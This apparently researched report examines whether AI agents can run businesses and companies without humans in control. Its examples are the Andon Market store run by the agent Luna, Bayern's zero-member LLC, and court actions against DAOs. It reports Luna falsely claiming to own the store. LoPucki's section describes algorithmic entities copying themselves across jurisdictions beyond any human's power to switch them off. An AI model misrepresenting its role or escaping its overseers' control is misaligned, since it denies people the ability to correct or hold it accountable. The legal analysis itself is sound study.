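An employer in the United States must register with the federal and state tax authorities, which again means naming an individual on the application for a tax number. It must also withhold tax from wages, pay its own share of Social Security and Medicare contributions, and file regular returns. Most states also require workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work. California requires it from the first employee, while Texas lets most private employers go without it.

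Form I-9 is the most direct requirement for a human. The federal government requires the form for every new employee to confirm that they may work in the country. Within three business days of the employee's first day, the employer or its representative must examine the employee's identity and work authorization documents and sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the documents appear genuine. Employers enrolled in E-Verify, a government service for checking work eligibility, can examine the documents over live video. The representative can be almost anyone, including a notary or a colleague, but the employer is liable for the representative's mistakes.

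| Task | What an AI agent can do | Where a human comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Search, negotiate, prepare the papers | Landlords usually want an authorised signatory |
| Guarantee of the rent | Draft it | An individual or another company with assets must give it |
| Employer tax registration | Fill in the forms | The federal application names an individual |
| Payroll | Calculate wages and tax, prepare returns | An authorised person signs the returns or appoints a payroll firm to do so |
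| Form I-9 | Send reminders, collect details | Someone must examine the documents and sign |
| Workers' compensation | Compare insurers and apply | The insurer decides whom it will deal with |

Payroll also creates a personal risk that limited liability does not remove. If a company keeps the tax it has withheld from wages, the IRS can recover the money from anyone who was responsible for paying it over and wilfully failed to. If an AI agent spent the withheld tax on something else, an owner who knew, or who recklessly ignored warnings, could owe the full amount. An owner with no reason to suspect anything would have a better defence, but one who gave software control of payroll and never checked it again might struggle to show that this wasn't reckless.

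### Andon Market

Andon Labs tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna works through security cameras, email and a phone line. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive.

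An archived copy of the shop's website calls Andon Market San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and attributes a slogan to "Luna, Owner". In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna also claimed to own and operate the store. Neither claim of ownership can be legally true, and Andon Labs' statements to journalists about the lease and staff suggest a much more conventional business.

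The tenant is Andon Labs. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in total. Luna's $100,000 could not have covered that, so the landlord was presumably relying on the start-up's ability to pay.

Andon Labs is also the employer. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that both are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company says it did this so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone. Luna also found and paid contractors for the shop, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

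It is less clear who holds the bank account. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under the name of its AI agent, Luna, lists access to the account among the things Luna controls and describes when Luna consults a human "Board". An agent can have access to an account without being the bank's customer, as a bookkeeper can. The customer is presumably Andon Labs or a company it controls. One of them presumably also holds the shop's business registration and its permit to collect sales tax, since only a legal person can hold either.

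Andon Labs appears to have replaced the AI model without any of this changing. In August, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows a screen in the shop that identifies Luna as Claude Fable 5.2.

### How much Luna decides

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only issued warnings and arranged more training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

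Saying that "an AI fired a human" overstates the AI's role, because humans raised the question, approved the answer and ended the employment. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an SFGate reporter wrote that humans still had to "rubber stamp" every decision. Luna's purchasing casts doubt on this. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large unnecessary orders and muddled staff schedules in the first two weeks. Someone may have approved the surplus candles, but if so, the approval step did not prevent the mistake. Andon Labs probably pays closer attention to decisions that could harm a worker than to those about stock.

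The staff also correct Luna. Slashdot quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview with a clerk who sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover built into the floor, mistaking it for a loose coaster. He called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but said it was almost as if he were running the store while an AI kept a checklist.

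Luna has not yet met its one financial goal. In April it predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had still made no profit by mid-August. SFGate found in September that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, local journalist Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs.

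The founders of Andon Labs say they want to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have, and that they have no plans for a chain of shops. But they also have a commercial interest in AI-run businesses. In September, the company announced Pion, a service that lets people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking. The company's reports of Luna's failures are more convincing than its slogans because they don't help it sell the service.

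Andon Labs has repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company again signed the lease. In the first weeks, according to the company's account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

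Mistakes like these rarely release a business from its contracts. An egg supplier has no reason to know whether a café owns a stove, so the café would probably have to pay for its eggs even under the optional rule in the UN model law.

### Companies that AI agents are said to have formed

The best-known claim is ClawBank's, that its AI agent Manfred formed a company. JBizNews identifies the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, and repeats ClawBank's statement that Manfred acted without any direct instruction to form it. BlockEden.xyz makes the strongest claim, that no human signed the founding documents, made a phone call or typed anything into the IRS website. Manfred also obtained an insured bank account in the company's name and a cryptocurrency wallet.

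Justice Conder developed Manfred to trade cryptocurrency, but it could not yet do so when ClawBank announced the company, according to TradeBytes (2026).

Testing the claim would require knowing who signed the Ohio filing, who was listed as the responsible party on the tax application, and whom the bank identified as the individual in control. ClawBank's announcement does not establish any of these. Ohio requires an LLC to appoint a statutory agent, its term for a registered agent, who has to accept the role. The statutory agent can be another company, so the filing could have gone through without a human signature. But the IRS and the bank would each have needed a human's name, as they would for any LLC.

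Fanatical Futurist (2026) notes that a human developer is behind ClawBank, which has an obvious commercial interest in the story. Nothing published so far supports the claim that the company has no human owner or controller. Conder is the obvious person for an investigator to question first.

Voss Consulting Group, which presents itself as an "AI-native" firm, tells a similar story in an online diary. In it, an AI forms a Wyoming LLC, pays $49 for a registered agent and applies for an account with Mercury, a financial technology company. Mercury then flags the application for review because of the firm's "unusual business structure". No independent report confirms any of this, and the diary does not establish who signed as organizer or whose name the IRS received. The flag is the most believable detail, since a financial company has good reason to check such an applicant closely.

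The launch announcement for Meow, the service Crawford used to form his Delaware company, says that an AI agent can now form a business that holds its own money (Arvanaghi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company and Open Your Business Bank*). But in the process described in Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, a human first takes the same steps Crawford took, and the wait after the identity check is about fifteen minutes. The AI agent therefore operates what Meow calls its "own" LLC for a human owner.

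### Who was in control

Luna's choice of stock and prices fits the second arrangement, in which a company is named on the papers and an AI agent makes the decisions. Its part in the dismissal was closer to the first, in which humans use an AI agent as a tool, because Andon Labs prompted the recommendation and could have rejected it. The arrangement can evidently differ between decisions made by one business on the same day. No US law yet treats Luna as the shop's manager, though a Delaware draft would create a company that an AI agent could legally manage. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

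Companies formed through Meow start in the first or second arrangement, depending on how closely the owner supervises the AI agent afterwards. Aineko LLC may be an example of the second, if Manfred does make its decisions. To place it in the third, ClawBank would have to show that no human owns the company, can replace its manager or can switch Manfred off. Manfred's developer could presumably switch it off at any time.

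## Can existing company law hold a company with no human in control?

Existing company law in the United States may allow a company with no human in control. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a person can form an LLC, commit it to follow a program's decisions and then leave, so that the company carries on without any members. The wording of several states' laws supports his argument, although the people who wrote those laws probably had other situations in mind. No court is known to have ruled on such a company. Company law in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom is less permissive.

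### The zero-member LLC

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) first described the idea, starting from the fact that software could now hold money. A program with a bitcoin wallet could take payments from customers and pay for its own computing without a bank. It could run a network of vending machines by paying people to install and refill them. But it couldn't own the machines or sue a customer, and Bayern saw that an LLC could do both.

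*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps. Suppose the T-shirt seller in Ohio wants her shop to carry on without her. First, she forms an LLC with herself as the only member. She then adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides, within any limits she sets. Next, she transfers to the company the computer that runs the program and any rights she holds in the software. Finally, she withdraws as a member.

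The LLC still owns the printing machine and owes the rent. Its operating agreement still gives legal effect to the program's decisions, and no member is left to change the agreement. Regulators and creditors can pursue the company like any other.

The second step resembles a lease that ties next year's rent to a published price index. The tenant owes the new rent even though the index is not a person. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) makes the general point that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the output of any process that people can observe. The software needs neither legal standing of its own nor intelligence.

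A court must be able to verify what the software decided. This is easy for a program that only sets prices, but harder for an AI agent that sends hundreds of emails a day. The agreement would have to specify which of those emails count as the company's decisions. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz argues that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts already enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

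Bayern develops the idea at length in his 2021 book, *Autonomous Organizations*, and argues that companies run entirely by software are less frightening than they sound.

### The 90-day rule

The dispute is mostly about the last step, the founder's withdrawal. Several states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under that act, an LLC dissolves upon "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". On its face, this means the T-shirt company would dissolve 90 days after the founder withdraws.

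Bayern thinks the founder can opt out of the 90-day rule. The model act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression, but not the 90-day rule. So if the founder's agreement provides that the company continues indefinitely without members, the agreement should prevail.

In 2014 he allowed that the omission might be an oversight. Later evidence makes that less likely. He pointed out in 2019 that, according to the official comment to the act's 2013 revision, its rules on dissolution are defaults, except for those on dissolution by a court or by state officials. The drafters seem to have meant to let owners change the 90-day limit, but it is unclear whether they meant to let owners abolish it.

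Other states word the rule differently. New York allows 180 days or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", as Bayern, Burri and colleagues note in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding a member.

Delaware's wording is less helpful to Bayern. Its LLC Act defines an LLC as having one or more members. A company that loses its last member dissolves unless someone becomes a member within 90 days or another period that the LLC agreement sets. The founder could set a period of 500 years, but under the statute the period is for admitting a new member, and here nobody would intend to admit one. In Bayern's favour, the same Act declares a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract".

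If the argument failed, the company would dissolve but would not cease to exist immediately. Dissolution begins a phase called winding up, in which the company sells its assets and pays its debts, and this can take years. The company remains a legal person throughout and can sue and be sued. Bayern suggests that software could control the company even during this phase, though only to close the business.

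### Would a court accept it?

Bayern's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who argued in a series of essays and a 2019 article that courts would not tolerate an LLC that permanently had no members. According to Bayern, much of Scherer's case rests on definitions. New York, for example, defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC.

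Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly allows an LLC to exist for a time with no members. Scherer also noted that the New York statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he took to suggest a human being. Bayern points out that companies have managed LLCs for decades despite the pronouns.

Bayern's arguments are the stronger ones in these exchanges, but they don't fully prove his case. The laws he cites allow for gaps in membership. His own example in 2014 was a family company whose last parent dies, leaving the children 30 days to decide whether to join. Another example is the shelf company, which a formation agent creates in advance and keeps until a customer wants it. In both cases, a human or another legal person is expected to take over. A court could accept every such gap and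 still hold that a company designed never to have members is different.

Scherer also argues that the result is absurd, and that courts avoid reading statutes in ways that produce absurd results. Bayern asks what a judge would do about it. He imagines that a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company, and somebody sues. Bayern asks whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money if the court declares the LLC dissolved. He also doubts that the neighbours would have any right to sue, since nobody has wronged them.

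This is a good reason for a court not to undo the sale, but a weaker reason to let the company continue, because a judge could leave past transactions alone and still order the company to wind up. Someone with a better claim than the neighbours might also bring the case, such as an unpaid supplier, a state official or an heir of the founder who wants the house.

### Two companies that own each other

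Bayern has a variant that avoids the 90-day rule. The T-shirt seller forms two LLCs, A and B, each with an operating agreement that defers to the program. She makes each company a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, which is a legal person, and neither has a human member.

LoPucki (2018), who opposes the whole idea, questions in *Algorithmic Entities* whether an LLC can exist without members, but accepts that this version, the pair, would probably work under the LLC laws of all or nearly all states. It also fits Delaware's definition, since a member there can be another LLC. Corporation laws usually stop a company from voting shares in its own parent, because directors could use those shares to keep themselves in office. LLC laws generally contain no such rule.

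A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any decision to interfere with the program needs the agreement of 990 of them, and 20 have promised in advance to vote no. A court can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks, but courts rarely do. A more practical version needs only four friends who support the project and agree that any change must be unanimous.

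The seller could obtain a tax number before she withdrew. After that, neither a zero-member LLC nor the pair could truthfully name a new responsible party to the IRS or an individual in charge to a bank. Bayern wrote in 2014 that a zero-member LLC could open a bank account, but that may be true only of its legal capacity. In the version with four friends, however, any of them could probably satisfy the bank.

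A cruder method, which Bayern mentions as a practical matter, is for the company's promoter to name a member who doesn't exist. Operating agreements are private, so the lie might go undiscovered until someone sued. Repeating it on a tax form would be a false statement to the authorities, and getting away with it wouldn't show that the law allows a company with no human in control.

### Corporations and their human directors

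Bayern built his method on LLCs because he thought that rules like Delaware's, which require human directors, ruled out corporations.

LoPucki found a possible way round this. Under another part of Delaware's corporation law, a board manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation. Several scholars read this as allowing a company to have no board. To test that reading, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation in Delaware. The state accepted its certificate, which declared that the company had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead.

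That is weak evidence, since Delaware checks only a certificate's form, but the text and the scholars he cites support him. A model corporation statute used in many other states goes further by expressly letting shareholders agree to abolish the board. Whoever takes over the board's powers also takes on directors' liability, but another company can fill that role.

LoPucki doubts that requiring human directors would achieve much. A company controlled by an algorithm could own the shares of a corporation, hire nominee directors and send them instructions. In Delaware, a majority shareholder can normally remove directors at any time by written consent. Nominees who depend on a shareholder for their position tend to follow instructions, whatever their legal duties. LoPucki cites two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies.

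### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

In 2017 Bayern and five European and British colleagues looked for similar openings in three other countries. They found some in all three, but each country's law still required human involvement at some point.

German lawyers have debated the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, a private company with no members, since 1915. One can arise by accident, for instance when a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Most German scholars think it can exist only briefly, until someone dissolves it. One of their main objections is that such a company has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make them. But Germany still requires a GmbH's directors to be human, so software could not lawfully be a director.

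Swiss law also requires humans on a company's governing body, though it doesn't forbid them from letting software run the business. A Swiss director who properly delegates to a human manager is liable only for choosing, instructing or supervising that manager badly. But if courts didn't accept handing decisions to software as proper delegation, the director could be liable for the software's decisions as if they were his own. Bayern and colleagues suggest that a shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses.

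A Swiss foundation is an alternative because it never has members. It is a fund dedicated to a purpose, such as maintaining an archive, and software could carry out that purpose. But it needs a board of human trustees, at least three according to the Swiss government, and a public authority supervises it permanently.

Britain requires a company to have a human director. LoPucki suggested appointing two companies as additional directors to outvote that person, but planned limits on corporate directors would make this harder if they take effect. Bayern and colleagues looked instead to the limited liability partnership, a separate British legal form with no board. It needs two members, which can both be companies, and they could agree to adopt a program's decisions as the partnership's own.

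Bayern and colleagues also considered what would happen if both members then left at the same moment. British law makes a member personally liable for carrying on a partnership for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here there would be no member to hold liable. Still, the partnership would probably not last. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar would eventually strike it off because nobody could sign its accounts. As of 2017, the researchers knew of no court case that had tested these methods. Their study also predates the identity checks Britain introduced in 2025.

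LoPucki reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 survey of eight foreign jurisdictions. Their laws were generally less open to companies run by algorithms than American law was. All eight required companies to have members or shareholders from the start, but allowed these to be other companies. The Cayman Islands was the most open. Its LLCs needed no human manager, did not have to report their members' names and could own one another in a circle.

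### Competition between governments

LoPucki, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, regards all this as a serious danger. He defines an algorithmic entity as a company in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation and the company's creator can no longer modify the algorithm. This definition is narrower than that of an AI-run company, whose owner may be able to switch the software off at any time.

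LoPucki thinks companies with no human in control would be more dangerous than those with a human in charge. Software might have no scruples, the threat of prison would not deter it, and it could cheaply copy itself into new companies. Bayern left this debate aside in 2019, but LoPucki quotes Bayern's earlier view that the risk is small because any willing human can already form a company and let software run it. LoPucki replies that even a careless human collaborator would refuse to do some things and would have something to lose.

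He also doubts that governments could stop these companies, because a company can form in one place and do business almost anywhere else. The law of the place where it formed still governs its internal organisation, so a founder needs only one government that allows companies without humans. Bayern makes the same point in favour of his method.

Governments also earn money from registering companies. LoPucki reports that fees and taxes from companies and similar entities supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A state that banned algorithmic control would risk losing customers, and the ban would have little effect if those customers went elsewhere. The arguments over Wyoming's registered agent bill in 2026 fit this account, since one of the main objections was that the state could lose more than a third of its filings.

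An existing company can also move or copy itself. LoPucki imagines ten places that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic companies. If a program had a company in each, on average one would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one place would allow them.

To prevent this, he says, governments would have to regulate how people program advanced AI, prohibit algorithms from controlling companies, make every company disclose its beneficial owners, and trace international payments as they happen. He thinks doing all this in time would be difficult or impossible.

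Later events partly contradicted him. He thought a bill in Congress that would have required companies to disclose their owners was unlikely to pass, citing an estimate that an earlier version had a 1% chance. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years later, so competition between states didn't prevent a federal law. The 2025 exemption for American companies then returned the United States to roughly where it was when he wrote, though the Treasury's stated reasons had nothing to do with states competing for fees.

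Daniel Gervais and John Nay, writing in *Science* in 2023, agree that entities no human directs may soon enter the legal system, but they are more hopeful about it. They argue that putting an AI system inside a legal entity could help control it by giving the law a definite target. They would rather build legal rules into AI agents and train other AI systems to check compliance than try to ban powerful AI.

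### What DAO laws mean by "algorithmically managed"

A few legislatures have explicitly allowed software to help run a company. Wyoming's 2021 law on DAOs let an LLC register as "algorithmically managed". The law originally gave management of such a company to its smart contract, a program on a blockchain that automatically carries out agreed rules. Wyoming changed this in 2022, and management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 that uses the term "smart contract-managed". Utah created a separate legal form for DAOs in 2023.

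Legislators wrote these laws for groups of people who vote with digital tokens, partly to protect those people from personal liability. The algorithm in a typical DAO counts the votes and releases the money. It doesn't decide what to buy or whom to hire, although the phrase "algorithmically managed" doesn't rule out more capable software.

DAO laws give little help to someone who wants a company with no humans. A Wyoming DAO is still an LLC with members, and ordinary LLC law fills any gaps in the DAO rules. Wyoming also requires that someone be able to update the smart contracts, which is hard to reconcile with LoPucki's idea of an algorithm that its creator can no longer change. The Marshall Islands normally requires at least one identified human behind each DAO. For Bayern's purposes, an ordinary LLC in a state with flexible rules would be simpler.

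### Laws that deny AI personhood

Other laws appear to point the opposite way. A 2022 Idaho law bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. All three laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators may have been at least as concerned about those as about AI.

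None of these laws would affect an ordinary company run by software. If the T-shirt seller owns an LLC and leaves every decision to an AI agent, the LLC is the legal person and the agent is its tool. A Utah court that enforced the company's lease would recognise the LLC's personhood, which nobody disputes. Utah's legislature passed its DAO law only a year before the ban, and apparently saw no conflict between them.

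The case of a zero-member LLC is harder to decide. Formally the answer is the same, because the company holds the rights and the software holds none. But Bayern says his method gives software "a very close surrogate for legal personhood", and an opponent could quote him to argue that a court upholding the arrangement would be recognising in substance what the legislature had forbidden. No court is known to have decided this question. It could also arise in Utah over a company formed in Delaware, because Utah's courts would have to reconcile their state's ban with the usual practice of respecting another state's company law.

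A law aimed at AI-run companies would have to deal with management as well as personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers. Delaware's draft bill takes the opposite approach. But even the Ohio wording restricts only who holds the position, so a human manager who approved everything the software proposed without reading it would still appear to comply.

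## How do courts and authorities act against an organisation run by software?

A court can give judgment against an organisation even if no one has found a human who runs it. Enforcing the judgment is harder, because it requires property within the court's reach, a person who can be made to pay, or a bank or other firm that will obey the court.

No court is known to have dealt with a company that an AI agent controlled on its own. The closest precedents are three disputes about cryptocurrency. Ooki DAO lost a case in 2023 after failing to appear. In 2024 a judge let a lawsuit against investors in Lido DAO go ahead because they could count as partners in it. A week later, an appeals court ruled that the US Treasury could not impose sanctions on the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could change.

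| Measure | What it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a lawsuit | A registered agent, a state office or another working channel | Very little, since courts accept substitutes |
| Default judgment | Proof of service and a connection with the country | Very little, but it doesn't collect the money |
| Freezing or seizing assets | Property within reach, usually held by a cooperating firm | A wallet whose key nobody will hand over |
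| Piercing the corporate veil | An owner with money who has abused the company | No owner, or one who behaved properly |
| Administrative dissolution | A registration to cancel | A replacement company, or no company at all |
| Orders to suppliers | A firm that must obey the court | Software that needs no such firm |

### Serving the papers

A claimant has to deliver the lawsuit papers to the defendant, a step lawyers call service. Suppose an AI agent has taken over the T-shirt seller's LLC and stops paying the warehouse rent. The landlord can deliver the papers to the company's registered agent, and service is valid even if no human at the company reads them. If the registered agent has resigned or can't be found, in Delaware the landlord can serve the secretary of state instead.

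Ooki DAO had no registered agent. It grew out of bZeroX LLC, whose software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices, partly with borrowed money. In August 2021 the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a DAO whose members voted with digital tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that they did this to escape regulation. In September 2022 it sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading platform without checking its customers' identities.

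The CFTC could not find an address or officer for Ooki, so it sent the complaint through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in Ooki's online forum. Judge William Orrick (2022) accepted this as valid service in October. Four groups with an interest in cryptocurrency, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, asked him to reconsider. They argued, among other things, that Ooki was a technology and so could not be sued.

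The judge rejected this in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). The token holders controlled the software and had voted to rename the organisation and to compensate victims of a theft. He treated them as an unincorporated association, which in California means two or more people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Ooki also plainly knew about the case, since its members had discussed it in the forum and held an informal vote on how to respond. As a precaution, he had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner too, because both still held tokens.

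A court could use the same approach for an AI-run company that answers only email or chat. A program that trades from its own wallet and has no token holders would be harder to sue, because it is not a group of persons and so does not meet the definition of an association. This problem does not arise with an LLC, so an AI agent that does business through one is easier to sue than Ooki was.

### Judgment by default

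If a defendant doesn't respond, the court can decide the case without it and treat the claimant's factual allegations as true. A company must appear in federal court through a lawyer, so an AI agent could not argue the case itself, though it might find and pay a lawyer to do so.

Nobody appeared in court for Ooki. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), issued on 8 June, imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently banned Ooki from trading in the markets the CFTC regulates.

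He called Ooki's silence a "strategic decision". One possible reason is that anyone who appeared in court might have identified themselves as a member and become personally liable, as the lawyer Jason Civalleri says in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. The law firm Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* suggests that there may have been no strategy, because no single token holder had a good reason to pay for everyone's defence. The owner of an LLC, by contrast, can hire a lawyer for the company without taking on its debts.

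The CFTC (2023) called the Ooki decision precedent-setting because the court held that a DAO is a "person" under the commodities law. The precedent is fairly weak because Ooki never contested the facts, although the industry groups argued the legal questions.

The Ooki case did change how another DAO behaved. In June 2024 a court held that a claimant had properly served Lido DAO through public postings. Lido's token holders then voted to give a Delaware company, Dolphin CL, LLC, up to 200,000 DAI (about $200,000 in digital tokens) to seek dismissal of the lawsuit and argue that Lido was not a legal person. The proposal, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned that Lido could lose its websites through a default judgment, as Ooki had.

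### Freezing and seizing assets

Once the landlord has a judgment, a court can order the bank to hand over the money in the T-shirt company's account, and a court officer can seize and sell the printing machine. Neither step needs the company's help, but they can't raise more than the company's assets are worth.

Freezing money before judgment is harder. In 1999 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets just because an ordinary creditor fears they will disappear. The landlord would have to use state procedures, which have their own conditions. Regulators such as the CFTC have wider powers, and English courts grant freezing orders more readily. An AI agent that reads the complaint could empty an account or wallet within minutes, before a freeze takes effect.

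Whether anyone can seize cryptocurrency depends on who holds the key to it. An exchange that keeps coins for a customer can freeze them much as a bank would, and the issuers of some dollar-pegged tokens can block them at a particular address. If only the owner has the key, a court can order the owner to pay but can't move the coins itself.

Ooki's treasury was probably of this kind. Kramer Levin cites an unverified website that valued it at more than $3 million, over four times the penalty. The firm thought the people with the keys were likely outside the United States and would not release the money voluntarily.

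Investigators do sometimes find the keys. In 2022 American authorities recovered about $3.6 billion in bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex, after a search warrant gave them access to an online account where a suspect had stored the keys. An AI agent also has to keep its key somewhere, and if it uses an ordinary rented server, the hosting firm may be able to give investigators a copy.

### Reaching the people behind the organisation

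If the T-shirt company can't pay, the landlord may try to collect from its owner by asking a court to pierce the corporate veil. Delaware courts consider whether the company had enough money for its business, whether it kept its own records, and whether the owner drained it or used it as a front. They also require an element of fraud or injustice, which an unpaid debt alone doesn't establish.

An owner who gave the company reasonable funds and kept her own money separate would probably not be personally liable, even if she barely supervised the AI agent. Liability would be more likely if she had moved each day's takings into her personal account. Delaware also requires members to return payouts if they knew the payouts would leave the company unable to cover its debts. This claim normally expires after three years.

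Veil piercing works only if the company has an owner with money, whether a human or another company. A zero-member LLC would have no owner, although a creditor might still pursue a founder who had set up the company to cheat people or had taken its money.

Ooki and Lido had no corporate veil shielding their members from liability. In a separate order settling its case against Bean and Kistner, the CFTC found them liable as members for debts arising from Ooki's violations. Another California court went further in a private lawsuit over the same platform. As the law firm Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* describes the ruling, anyone who held the DAO's token at the relevant time could be jointly and severally liable for its wrongs, meaning a claimant could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

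The Lido case shows how this could affect large investors. Lido pools customers' ether, a cryptocurrency, and puts it up as collateral for checking transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Customers receive 90% of the rewards, and Lido keeps 5%. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's own tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered. The three founders were apparently beyond the reach of American courts, but Samuels also sued four investment firms.

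In *Order re Motions to Dismiss* (18 November 2024), Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Dolphin's argument that Lido was only autonomous software, because Lido allegedly had a treasury, employed more than 70 people and made decisions by vote. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to.

The judge allowed the claims against three of the firms to continue. Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens and allegedly helped guide Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had spent $25 million and then used its votes to approve the sale of more tokens to itself. He dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed little more than that it had bought tokens.

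The judge had to assume at that stage that Samuels's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that any of the firms was a partner. He also left open whether the partnership might include only the founders or everyone who held a token. In September 2025 the court found that the right to private arbitration had lapsed because nobody had asked for it until months into the case, according to Donoho (2025), in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*.

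People who only write software may face less legal risk than those who help run a business with it. In February 2025 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the developers of Uniswap, an automated exchange on which strangers had sold worthless tokens. Donoho explains that the developers did not count as sellers, because they had only written code that buyers and sellers used to trade with each other.

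An LLC therefore gives someone with a claim against an AI-run business a defendant that is easy to serve, but it also protects the investors, who might have had to pay if the business were a DAO without a legal form.

### Dissolving the company

A state can end a company's legal existence without finding its owner or its money. Delaware cancels an LLC's certificate after three years of unpaid annual tax, and sooner if the company has no registered agent. The state's attorney general can also ask a court to cancel the certificate of an LLC that has abused its powers. Wyoming has dissolved companies at the Sheridan address.

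A company that deals with banks and landlords will have practical problems if it loses its registration, because they may ask for proof that it is in good standing. The company still owes its debts, and creditors can still claim its assets.

The software would keep running after the company was dissolved. An AI agent could continue ordering shirts in the company's name, and a supplier who didn't check the register would not notice. The agent could also arrange a replacement company if a human helped with the bank and the tax number. Dissolution was not an option against Ooki, which had no certificate that a state could cancel.

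### Orders to the firms it depends on

The Ooki case had its clearest effect through an order to other businesses. The court's *Judgment* (2023) ordered Ooki to take down its trading pages. It also required any American web host or domain registrar that learned of the order to remove the pages under its control, preserve its records and tell the CFTC about any other Ooki websites. The judge reasoned that his ban on Ooki's trading might have no effect unless the website was removed.

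This worked, at least in part. Lido's 2024 proposal described "successful takedowns" of Ooki's web services. But the trading software was on a blockchain, where thousands of computers hold copies. Kramer Levin notes that skilled users could still reach such programs without the website, and that blocking them on the blockchain would take a coordinated international effort.

Another court might not go as far. American injunctions normally bind only the defendant, its representatives and people working together with it. The industry groups opposed removing the website, but no hosting firm took part in the hearing to object on its own behalf.

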